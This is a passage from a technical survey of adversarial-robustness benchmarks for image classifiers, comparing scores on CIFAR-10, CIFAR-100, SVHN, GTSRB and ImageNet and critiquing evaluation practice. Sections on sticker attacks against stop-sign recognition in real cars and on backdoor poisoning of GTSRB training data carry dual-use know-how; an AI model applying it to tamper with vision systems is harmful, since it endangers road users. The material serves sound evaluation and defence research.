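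- Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model had classified correctly. Some of them may also look like another class after the attack, which would lower the human score.
- AutoAttack was trying to fool the network. An attacker who aimed at people might fool them more often.

The missed clean images make the test look more flawed than it is, while the unchecked images and the untargeted human weaknesses make it look less flawed. The close match between the human score and the predicted plateau is therefore weaker support than it seems, especially since the second formula gives a plateau of 87%.

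Bartoldson and colleagues also propose removing the 727 invalid images from the test, which raises their model's score to 79.49% and average human accuracy to 96.46%. But they looked for invalid images only among the model's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. The list also depends on the model, because an attack on another network would change the same photographs differently. For a fair comparison, people would have to check every attacked image for every model.

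A human ceiling near 90% is compatible with Yang and colleagues' argument that a perfectly robust CIFAR-10 classifier exists at 8/255. Such a classifier could score perfectly even where its labels differ from people's, because it could label every image near a stored horse image "horse", including one that now looks like a dog.

Work on ImageNet pictures by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, which Bartoldson and colleagues cite, also supports the main finding. Small changes to the pictures fooled people more easily when the changes were made to attack a robust network. A weak network fails on changes that mean nothing to a person, but an attack on a robust network has to alter features that people use too. Invalid images should therefore become a bigger problem as models improve.

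### What CIFAR-100 adds

Researchers can run their CIFAR-10 code on CIFAR-100 almost unchanged, but the models must then learn many similar classes from only 500 training images each. *Robust Alignment* compares methods on CIFAR-100 in the expectation that this dataset is closer to large real-world tasks. It also cites a concern that CIFAR-10 may not represent ordinary network training well.

The highest robust accuracy in Croce and colleagues' tables is 42.66%, from a 2023 WideResNet-70-16 with 75.22% clean accuracy. A MeanSparse model is second at 42.25%, although Bunzel lists it first at 44.78%. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 41.80% robust and 83.08% clean accuracy. It would be the better choice for many uses, since its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher than the WideResNet's and its robust accuracy is less than 1 point lower.

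A 2019 method that began with a pre-trained network scored 54.92% on CIFAR-10 and 28.42% on CIFAR-100. The best scores are now 19 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 14 points higher on CIFAR-100, which are relative increases of 34% and 50%. Bunzel describes progress on CIFAR-100 as much slower than on CIFAR-10, which is true in percentage points but not relative to the starting scores.

Bunzel's average loss of clean accuracy for robust models on CIFAR-100, 17.47 points, is also too high. The reported loss for the leading MeanSparse model, 20.21 points, is 95.34 minus 75.13, but 95.34% is the undefended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same mistake explains the largest loss in the CIFAR-100 results. The 13.96-point average for exact matches is more reliable because it leaves out the affected networks.

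Gains on CIFAR-10 don't always appear on CIFAR-100. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for three pairs of models. The first pair is from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), the second from *Robust Alignment* and the third from Croce and colleagues' tables.

| Method | Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMFF | WideResNet-34-10 | 49.10% | 26.22% |
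| FSR | WideResNet-34-10 | 49.15% | 22.16% |
| AWP | ResNet-18 | 50.09% | 25.16% |
| RPAT | ResNet-18 | 50.75% | 27.63% |
| Training with synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 34.64% |
| Light recipe for transformers | XCiT-L12 | 57.58% | 35.08% |

EMFF and FSR are level on CIFAR-10 but 4 points apart on CIFAR-100, far more than the sampling error of about 0.4 points in each score. The order reverses in the last pair. XCiT is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches, and its makers trained it on ImageNet before CIFAR. Earlier training on many classes probably helps more on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images.

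A method that mainly sharpens the boundaries between ten distinct classes may do little for similar classes, such as the maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. A method that needs many examples per class may also fail, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images of each class, and a synthetic image generator has only those to learn from. Settings tuned on CIFAR-10 may also be wrong for CIFAR-100. These comparisons can't separate the causes, but they show that a defence meant for many classes needs to be tested on a dataset that has many.

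The ceiling for CIFAR-100 is unknown because Bartoldson and colleagues studied only CIFAR-10. It is probably lower than CIFAR-10's, because people may struggle to tell an otter from a beaver, or a boy from a man, even in a clean image this small.

### What 32 × 32 photographs cannot test

A CIFAR image measures 32 by 32 pixels. If a 4.5-metre car fills 30 of the 32 columns, each pixel covers about 15 centimetres of it. A sticker 5 centimetres square would fill a ninth of one pixel, and a number plate would be about three pixels wide. So neither dataset can test whether a model relies on fine detail or resists changes to it. A defence tested on them may also depend on a property of small images, or need too much computation on large ones.

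The scenes are also simple, with one main object and one label per picture, so a model never has to find a pedestrian in a busy street or decide which of several objects matters. The usual attack changes the stored pixel values directly, whereas a physical attacker changes the object and cannot control the distance, angle, lighting or camera. L∞ robustness may not even carry over to ordinary bad weather. Croce and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the test set, in which an undefended model scored 74.4% in heavy fog and three L∞-trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%.

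### Years of tuning to the same test images

Researchers have compared models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images since 2009, and often use them to make training decisions as well as to report results. Bartoldson and colleagues chose training settings such as batch size (the number of images per training step) by accuracy on attacked test images. Others may use test images to decide when to stop training. Both practices make the final score slightly too high.

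If a team tests 20 equally good versions of a model on the same 10,000 images and reports the best score, that score will tend to be too high. At an accuracy of 73.7%, each score has a standard error of 0.44 points, so the best would be about 0.8 points too high on average if the scores varied independently. The real bias should be smaller, because similar models fail on many of the same images. Such a bias could explain the gap between the two 2023 records, 70.69% and 71.07%, but not a rise of 30 points since 2018.

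In 2018, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether years of tuning had overfitted classifiers to the CIFAR-10 test set. They drew about 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, which was still available then, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Most classifiers lost between 4 and 10 points of accuracy on the new images, but newer models tended to lose less than older ones. Overfitting from years of tuning should have made the newer models lose more, so the new images were probably just slightly harder. The study used clean images, so it provides only indirect evidence about robust accuracy.

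Tuning a defence to the attack may be the greater danger. A defence can do well against AutoAttack's four attacks and fail against another, which is why RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks. The MeanSparse results may be an example of this. AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples on ordinary models. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* introduced an attack that lets the search go beyond the perturbation budget, then brings the image back within it. Across 105 robust models, this attack succeeded more often than AutoAttack and needed 38 times fewer forward passes.

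## SVHN and GTSRB: street numbers and traffic signs

SVHN comes from the task of reading house numbers for Google's maps, and GTSRB from the task of recognising road signs for driver-assistance systems. RobustBench covers neither dataset, so the attacks and perturbation budgets behind published scores vary more than they do for the CIFAR sets.

### House numbers from Street View

To build SVHN, Netzer and colleagues used a program to find house numbers in Street View photographs of urban areas in several countries. They set it to accept doubtful matches so that the dataset would include hard cases, and 99% of the matches were false alarms. Paid workers discarded these and labelled each digit in the rest. Netzer and colleagues used a much stricter setting for the 531,131 extra training images, so those digits are easier to read than the ones in the main training and test sets.

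In the original photographs, the digits were between 9 and 403 pixels tall, with a median of 28. Netzer and colleagues extended the box around each digit to a square before resizing it to 32 × 32. This preserves the digit's proportions but, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* points out, brings neighbouring digits into the picture. The correct label is always the digit in the middle. If a crop of the 1 in "16" also shows most of the 6, an attack only has to make the model classify the 6 instead.

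The 26,032 test digits in SVHN come from 13,068 house numbers, and digits from the same number usually share a font, lighting and blur. At a robust accuracy of 64%, the standard error is 0.30 percentage points if each digit is treated as an independent sample, and 0.42 if each house number is.

### The same ten labels as MNIST

MNIST and SVHN have the same ten classes, so if a defence works on MNIST and fails on SVHN, the number of classes can't be the reason. The comparison doesn't show which other difference matters. SVHN digits are mostly printed, vary in colour, and appear against cluttered backgrounds beside other digits. Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy on SVHN at 98%, with most errors due to blur, low resolution or confusion between the digit and its background.

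Rounding pixels to black or white, which protects MNIST models, is of little use on SVHN. Netzer and colleagues got 63.3% accuracy with features computed from black-and-white versions of the images, compared with 90.6% for features learned from grey versions. Their conversion program typically failed to separate the digit from its background.

### Robust accuracy on SVHN

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) has one of the highest SVHN scores, 64.01% under AutoAttack at L∞ 8/255, about 3 points above earlier results. It trained the same network design, WideResNet-28-10, on three datasets with 50 million synthetic images each:

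| Dataset | Clean | AutoAttack | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.56% | 64.01% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.27% | 67.17% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.58% | 38.83% | 46% |

The SVHN model is more accurate than the CIFAR-10 model on clean images but less accurate under attack, so an easy classification task isn't always easy to defend, even with only ten classes. One wrong digit makes a whole house number wrong. If errors were independent, a model with 64% accuracy per digit would read only 26% of three-digit numbers correctly.

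The choice of attack seems to matter more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports results for a ResNet-18 on both:

| Training | SVHN, 20-step PGD | SVHN, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.67% | 45.94% | 52.72% | 47.95% |
| TRADES | 57.27% | 46.45% | 52.82% | 48.96% |
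| MART | 58.78% | 43.60% | 55.15% | 47.63% |
| PGD with a separate budget for each image | 61.81% | 49.73% | 56.25% | 49.96% |

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the SVHN scores by 10 to 15 points and the CIFAR-10 scores by 4 to 8. MART, which gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong, scores higher than ordinary PGD training and TRADES under PGD but lower than both under AutoAttack. An SVHN comparison based only on PGD results could easily rank the wrong method first.

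Perturbation budgets for SVHN also vary. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses 0.02, or about 5/255, for SVHN, compared with 8/255 for CIFAR-10. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trained its SVHN models at 4/255 because adversarial training at 8/255 had given "weak and inconsistent results".

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses seven datasets, including SVHN but not GTSRB, to measure how often a model's answer stays correct when the change within the budget is random instead of chosen by an attacker. In most cases, adversarial training protected models against random changes better than methods designed specifically for them.

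### When training fails on SVHN

Adversarial training fails on SVHN in two ways. In one, as with FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the model resists only the attack used in training. *Make Some Noise* (2022) tested several one-step methods. These are robust accuracies for a WideResNet-28-10, trained and tested at each budget:

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.0% | 31.5% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
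| FGSM with a random start | 83.8% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 84.6% | 67.3% | 39.5% | 24.7% |
| N-FGSM | 84.1% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 40.5% |

The FGSM model at 8/255 still had 91% clean accuracy, so the problem shows up only under a stronger attack. N-FGSM, which adds random noise to the image before the single step, avoided the problem.

In the other kind of failure, the model never learns to read digits. SVHN's classes are uneven, and 5,099 of the 26,032 test digits are ones, so a program that always answers "1" scores

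5,099 / 26,032 = 19.6%

GradAlign, which penalises sharp changes in the gradient close to an image, had a clean accuracy of 19.3% at 10/255 and 19.5% at 12/255, so its networks almost certainly gave this constant answer. Some runs also failed at smaller budgets. Average clean accuracy was 68.4% at 6/255, with a standard deviation of 34.5 points, and 42.6% at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 32.7 points. These figures are consistent with three runs per budget, with one stuck near 19.6% at 6/255 and two at 8/255.

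Adversarial training can lead a network to give every image the same answer, because no attack can change that answer. Early in training, the network has learned only weak clues to the digit, and a strong attack can reverse them. The network may then achieve a lower loss by ignoring the image and giving the most common classes the highest scores. *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (2021) reported a similar problem on SVHN, where three methods, including its own, stopped at about 23% accuracy.

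*Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) suggests another cause. Its networks collapsed on SVHN at L2 budgets of 0.5 and above. It also used an image generator to turn SVHN digits into other digits, and many of the generated images were at an L2 distance of about 1 from the originals. A change of 0.5 could therefore take a training image halfway to another digit and leave its label in doubt. This could make training harder, but it can't fully explain the GradAlign results, where some runs succeeded and others failed on the same images at the same budget. SVHN also passes the class-separation test at 8/255, though that test covers only collected images.

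Gentler adversarial training helps on SVHN. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) got better AutoAttack results for most methods by starting with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05. *ZeroGrad* (2021), which ignores the smallest gradient entries to keep one-step training from failing, had to ignore more of them on SVHN. It suggests this is because much of each picture is not part of the house number. Accuracy also peaked early and then declined, so the paper used a validation set to choose the best version of the model.

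Anyone who trains on SVHN should check for a clean accuracy near 19.6%, test with a many-step attack, and report every run, including failed ones.

### German traffic signs

To build GTSRB, Stallkamp and colleagues filmed about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany in 2010. They labelled 144,769 pictures of 2,416 signs in 70 classes, then dropped every sign with fewer than 30 pictures and every class with fewer than nine signs. That left 43 classes, so GTSRB is missing the rarest types of sign on German roads.

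The colours and shapes of signs have legal meanings. A red-edged circle forbids something, a red-edged triangle warns of a danger, and a blue disc gives an instruction. Within each group, only the number or symbol differs. Classifiers in the 2011 competition mostly confused signs from the same group, such as two speed limits. The table shows accuracy on clean images for the best human tester, a committee of colour networks and a single grey network:

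| Group | Best person | Colour committee | Grey network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 98.32% | 99.47% | 98.61% |
| Other prohibitions | 99.87% | 99.93% | 99.87% |
| End of a restriction | 98.89% | 99.72% | 94.44% |
| Instructions | 100.00% | 99.89% | 97.18% |
| Dangers | 99.21% | 99.07% | 98.03% |
| Unique signs, such as stop | 100.00% | 99.22% | 98.63% |
| All | 99.22% | 99.46% | 98.31% |

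The grey network does worst on signs that end a restriction. These signs have no red rim, and its absence is harder to detect without colour. Colour may not be the only reason, though, because the two systems also differ in image size and number of networks. A grey network can evidently recognise most signs by their shapes and symbols.

The top entry on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's leaderboard has 99.71% accuracy on clean GTSRB images, which leaves little room for improvement. GTSRB is also easier to defend than CIFAR-10, even though it has 43 classes and CIFAR-10 has 10. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adversarial training gave about 29 points more robust accuracy on GTSRB, with its darkest images removed, than on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget. Sign designers try to make signs easy to tell apart, which probably helps.

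### Common and rare signs

The most common sign in the GTSRB test set is the 50 km/h speed limit, with 750 images. Always guessing it scores

750 / 12,630 = 5.9%

On GTSRB, a model that always predicts the most common class scores well above the 2.3% expected from random guessing among 43 classes, but far below the 19.6% it would score on SVHN. A model that has collapsed to a constant answer is therefore easier to spot on GTSRB.

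Six GTSRB classes have only 60 test images each, from two physical signs per class. If an attack broke every image in these six classes and none in the others, robust accuracy would still be 97.1%, because the six classes make up only 360 of the 12,630 test images. The average of the 43 class accuracies would be 86.0%. The stop sign class has 270 test images, so a model that fails on all of them loses only 2.1 points of overall robust accuracy.

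Stallkamp and colleagues count every error equally because they consider all signs equally important, however often they appear. But this gives the 50 km/h sign 12.5 times as much weight as the 20 km/h sign. An average over classes fits their reasoning better, although a class with only two physical signs is too small to score reliably. Neither average accounts for how dangerous an error is, so reading 30 km/h as 120 km/h counts the same as reading it as 20 km/h.

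### Stickers on a stop sign

Traffic signs are a natural subject for physical attacks, in which someone alters an object before a camera photographs it. An attacker may have no access to a car's software but can easily reach a sign. Signs are also flat and cheap to print, and GTSRB is a public dataset of them with well-known classifiers.

The best-known test is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). They built one classifier for GTSRB, with 95.7% clean accuracy, and one for the 17 most common signs in LISA, the American dataset, with 91%. They had no physical German stop signs to attack, so they replaced the stop sign images in GTSRB with American ones from LISA.

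Researchers used a program to design black and white stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The program could change only the sign's surface, and the stickers were designed to work across many photographs of the sign. They are easy to see but look like ordinary graffiti. The researchers photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. They then filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

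| Classifier | Altered sign | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Printed poster of a stop sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA | Real stop sign with stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB | Real stop sign with stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The 80% is 12 of 15 photographs, so its standard error is about 10 percentage points. In one of the three photographs where the attack missed its chosen label, the classifier still answered wrongly, with "keep right". Eykholt and colleagues also had full knowledge of the classifiers and cropped each picture by hand. With random crops, the GTSRB attack produced the chosen speed limit only 60% of the time, but the classifier misread the sign every time.

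This shows that an adversarial change can still work after printing and at different distances and viewing angles. It doesn't measure GTSRB robustness in general, because it covered only stop signs, with American signs replacing the German ones. The stop sign images also came from different cameras than the other classes, so the network may have learned to recognise them partly by picture quality.

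The usual L∞ tests on GTSRB exclude such stickers but allow changes to the background around the sign, which an attacker using stickers cannot make.

Researchers still use GTSRB classifiers this way. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) printed attacked signs on A4 paper and photographed them from several distances and angles. A sign on A4 is at most 21 centimetres wide, while an American stop sign is 76, so the printed sign at 5 metres looks no bigger than the real one at 18 metres. Distances from such tests therefore don't apply directly to a road.

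### Do the attacks work on commercial cars?

Altered traffic signs sometimes fool real cars, but the published success rates are a poor guide to how often. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system during real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 and found a much lower success rate.

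Wang and colleagues reproduced three attacks, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used them to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. They designed the stickers using public models trained on datasets other than GTSRB, and drove past each sign three times. Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two worked every time. Both involved the stop sign and the same car.

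The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar model. The figures aren't quite equivalent, because the original papers mostly reported success per picture, while Wang and colleagues measured it per whole drive past a sign.

A car's memory may explain much of the difference. In three of the four cars, a sign that was visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed its position. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, then:

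- hiding a real sign succeeds with probability pⁿ
- making a fake sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works on each frame with probability p = 0.5, then over n = 10 frames hiding a sign succeeds 0.1% of the time and faking one succeeds 99.9% of the time. Even with p = 0.875, the rate Eykholt and colleagues measured from a moving car, hiding would succeed only 26% of the time. They had expected cars to take a majority vote over several frames, and an attack with that rate would nearly always succeed against such a vote. Real frames are not independent, since an attack that works in one often works in the next, so the effect of memory is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

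Later results fit this explanation. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), two commercial systems displayed a speed limit or a "children crossing" warning in response to fake signs in 97% of runs. A low success rate for attacks that hide signs is therefore not evidence that a car will ignore fake ones.

### Backdoors

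Researchers also often use GTSRB to study backdoors, where an attacker tampers with the training data. The attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training images and gives them a chosen target label. The trained model classifies normal signs correctly but outputs the target label when an image contains the trigger. In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated the attack with a yellow sticker on an American stop sign.

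Papers on backdoor attacks usually report clean accuracy and the share of test images with the trigger that receive the target label. That share should exclude images that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, even a model without a backdoor would score about 6% on GTSRB when the target is the 50 km/h sign, and about 10% on CIFAR-10 for any target.

Uneven class sizes also change the meaning of the poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker alters. On GTSRB, a rate of 1% is 392 images, which would outnumber the 210 genuine training images in the 20 km/h class but not the 2,250 in the 50 km/h class. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, and every class has 5,000. Some attacks alter only images that already have the target label, so they can poison at most 0.5% of the GTSRB training set if the target is the 20 km/h sign. Researchers should therefore test both a common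 and a rare target class, and name the classes they used.

The number of classes affects backdoor detection. For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest mark that would make a model assign every image to that class. It flags a possible backdoor if one mark is unusually small. GTSRB requires 43 searches, compared with ten for CIFAR-10, but the additional results make it easier to judge whether a mark is unusually small. Rare classes may complicate this, because their marks could differ in size even without a backdoor.

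### Cropping, resizing and other countries

Every GTSRB picture is cropped around one sign, and a classifier must assign it to one of 43 classes. A driving system must first find the sign in a full camera image, and it must also reject objects that aren't signs. The GTSRB pictures were all taken in Germany, by day, with one camera. German warning signs are white triangles with red edges, while American ones are usually yellow diamonds, so even a robust GTSRB model has learned little about American warning signs.

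Results also depend on how researchers resize the pictures. In the 2011 competition, the grey network received 32 × 32 pixels in one channel, or 1,024 values. The colour committee received 48 × 48 pixels in three channels, or 6,912 values, after its designers cropped the border around each sign. An attacker could change almost seven times as many values in the colour version.

Enlarging a 15 × 15 picture to 32 × 32 creates more than four pixels for each original one, so a digital attack can add detail finer than the camera recorded. Shrinking a 222 × 193 picture to the same size merges about 42 original pixels into each new one. Stallkamp and colleagues add that resizing can distort a sign if the picture isn't square. Robust accuracies on GTSRB are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same crop, image size and number of channels.

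## ImageNet and its reduced versions, including Tiny ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet in 2006 and took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Her team gathered candidate pictures from image search engines, and about 49,000 online workers checked them between 2008 and 2010.

### Two datasets with one name

"ImageNet" can mean the full collection of over 14 million images, often called ImageNet-21k, or the 1,000-class contest set, ImageNet-1k. Almost all robustness scores are for the contest set, in which no class contains another. The full collection is harder to score because its categories overlap. One picture is labelled "mammal" and another "German shepherd", so a sensible answer can count as an error. The full collection also has no official split into training and test images.

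In 2021 the maintainers of ImageNet removed 2,702 categories of people from the full collection, leaving about 19,000 categories. They also released a version of the contest set with faces blurred in about 17% of its pictures. The blurring hardly changed clean accuracy, but researchers should still report which version they used.

### Cropping and resizing

The contest pictures vary greatly in size. Fish photographs alone range from 75 × 56 to 4,288 × 2,848 pixels. The usual preprocessing resizes each picture until its shorter side has 256 pixels, then cuts a 224 × 224 square from the middle. This keeps about 57% of a 500 × 375 photograph, so an object near the edge may be cropped out before any attack begins.

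Small differences in resizing and cropping can change results. In 2022, the maintainers of RobustBench discovered that their test resized and cropped corrupted ImageNet images, which were already 224 × 224 pixels. Removing the extra step swapped the top two models in the ranking.

The input size of the network matters too. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained a ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, on 224 × 224 images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, list its scores at two test sizes:

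| Test size | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| 336 × 336 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |

The larger gains under L2 and L1 are probably due mostly to the fixed perturbation budgets. At the larger image size, the same visible change has an L2 norm 1.5 times as large and an L1 norm 2.25 times as large, so the same budget allows a smaller visible change.

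L2 budgets for ImageNet also differ greatly between papers. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, uses 64/255, or about 0.25. That is an eighth of the budget in the table above and about a fiftieth of the 12.3 that Dong and colleagues allowed.

A small share of ImageNet pictures are black and white. Programs normally copy their grey channel into red, green and blue channels, so an attack at 4/255 can give them a faint tint. These pictures are too few to affect the overall score much, but anyone who studies colour should score them separately.

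### What only ImageNet tests

The contest set includes 118 breeds of dog. Many pairs of breeds differ only in details such as the shape of an ear, which a 32 × 32 picture would barely show. An untargeted attacker can therefore succeed by changing the prediction to any of many similar breeds, and a defence has to protect fine detail as well as overall shape.

Having many classes can also make a defence hard to build. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, detect attacks with an image generator that learns what each class looks like. If the classifier labels a picture "cat" but the generator cannot produce a similar cat, the detector flags the picture. They warn that training gets harder as the number of classes rises, because the generator is more likely to collapse early and produce only a few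 kinds of image. Success with ten classes is therefore weak evidence that such a detector would work with 1,000.

Adversarial logit pairing, which adds a training penalty for differences between the class scores of an image and its attacked version, has a mixed record. Its inventors reported in 2018 that it kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye soon reduced that to 0.6% with a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10 at today's usual budget, however, Zhang and colleagues measured 48.41% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with this penalty, about 2 percentage points more than for ordinary PGD training. The ImageNet test used four times the budget now usual for that dataset, which may explain the failure better than the dataset itself does.

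Large images also suit different networks from small ones. WideResNets lead on the CIFAR sets, while vision transformers and ConvNeXts lead on ImageNet. A common transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts its input into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 picture yields 196 patches but a CIFAR picture would yield only four. *S2O* (2026), which adds statistics of a network's weights to adversarial training, therefore shrinks the patches to 4 × 4 for CIFAR-10. The first layer also affects robustness on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues replaced the layer that cuts the picture into separate patches with several convolutional layers, which process overlapping areas, and robust accuracy rose substantially.

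### The best results at 4/255

An untargeted L∞ attack at 4/255 is the most common ImageNet test, according to *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022). The highest AutoAttack score for an adversarially trained network seems to be 71.0%, which Wang, Li and colleagues reached in 2024 with their AdvXL method. The table shows the rise to that score. Its first row is from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), and the rest are from the AdvXL paper's own comparison.

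| Year | Network | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Swin-B | 10 passes through ImageNet-1k | 74.36% | 38.61% |
| 2022 | ViT-B/16 | 300 passes through ImageNet-1k | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 300 passes through ImageNet-1k | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 2024 | ViT-H/14 with AdvXL | ImageNet-1k and over a billion web images | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| 2024 | ViT-g/14 with AdvXL | ImageNet-1k and over a billion web images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

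The first two results appeared in the same month, and the paper with the lower score described it as a new record. Its ViT-B reached 34.62%, 19 points below the ViT-B of the same size in the second row. The second model's longer training probably explains most of the gap. That training used a weaker attack, with two steps instead of five, but still took about 15 times as much computation. Beating a briefly trained ImageNet model may therefore be weak evidence that a new defence is effective.

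AdvXL saves computation by starting with small pictures and a weak attack. For the ViT-g/14, which has about a billion weights, the stages were:

1. 5.12 billion training samples at 84 × 84 pixels, with a two-step attack
2. 38.4 million samples at 224 × 224, with a three-step attack
3. 6.4 million samples at 336 × 336

The web pictures have captions instead of class labels. The network learns to match each attacked picture to its caption, which a previously trained text encoder turns into a list of numbers. At test time, the encoded names of the 1,000 classes replace the captions.

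In a trial with a ViT-B/16, pre-training at 112 × 112 instead of 224 × 224 cut the computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.0 points. Without the short final stage at full size, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training the record model with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have required about 20 times as much computation.

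They put the computation for the ViT-g/14 at 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 16 times the figure for the Swin-L, and say that training at this scale takes thousands of days on a single AI chip. The operation counts match one forward pass for each attack step plus one for the weight update. They seem to leave out the gradient calculations, which would roughly triple them, so they are not comparable with the 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for the CIFAR-10 record.

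More varied data helped even without longer training. Adding the full ImageNet collection raised a ViT-L/16's accuracy under PGD by 1.1 points with the number of samples fixed. Larger networks also needed more data. A ViT-H/14 did slightly worse than the smaller ViT-L/16 when both trained on ImageNet-1k alone, but 2.2 points better when training included the full collection.

Bunzel names a different leader, a MeanSparse version of Swin-L with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, but covers only models on RobustBench, which do not include AdvXL. The MeanSparse score is also probably too high, for the reasons given for CIFAR-10. Of the 30 ImageNet models Bunzel examined, 29 used no extra training data, so the leaderboard is a better guide to training methods than to the highest robustness anyone has reached. The average clean accuracy of the leaderboard's robust models rose from 62.56%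 for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, compared with 91.0% for the best undefended model.

### Newer work from 2025 and 2026

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on attacked web images from the start. It then classified ImageNet pictures by comparing them with the class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. Its clean accuracy was 74.8% and its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 60.0%, about the same as the Swin-L's. Earlier methods briefly trained an existing model of this kind on attacked ImageNet pictures, and the best of them scored 42.5%.

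Most research groups cannot train at this scale. *Generalist++*, for example, used a ResNet-50 and cut the attack from ten steps to three to save computation. It improved on ordinary adversarial training by about 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points in accuracy under AutoAttack.

Some defences clean up the input before classifying it. *CLIPure* (2025) does this to the internal representation of an image in a model that links pictures and text, and tests it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It reports 91.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly higher than human accuracy in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, so the attack may have been too weak. The paper notes that one way of running the clean-up hides gradients from the attacker. Such results need testing with attacks designed for the defence before they count as records on either dataset.

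Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether four robust ImageNet models classify images as people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures to which two of the models confidently gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". For each of 1,008 pictures, ten people then chose between the two answers.

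Each model agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to set it against another model. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two models must match each person's answer. Seventeen other robust models, which had no part in making the pictures, provide better evidence. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult for robust models, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, high robust accuracy at 4/255 evidently does not guarantee that a model divides the classes as people do.

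### Testing on fewer images

Running AutoAttack on all 50,000 validation images takes a lot of computation. Its last attack, Square Attack, normally makes up to 5,000 queries for each image that has survived the earlier attacks. If 60% of the images survive, Square Attack alone requires 150 million forward passes, equal to 117 passes through the training set. Researchers therefore usually test on a sample.

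RobustBench uses a fixed set of 5,000 validation images, which takes a tenth of the computation needed for the full validation set. At a robust accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 0.7 points. Every model is tested on the same images, so a comparison between two models is more precise than that figure suggests. But the set has only about five images per class, too few to show which classes are fragile. Researchers may also tune their defences to these images over time, as they may have done with the CIFAR-10 test set.

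Others draw 1,000 images at random. Reznik and colleagues used such a sample to compare their four models at 4/255:

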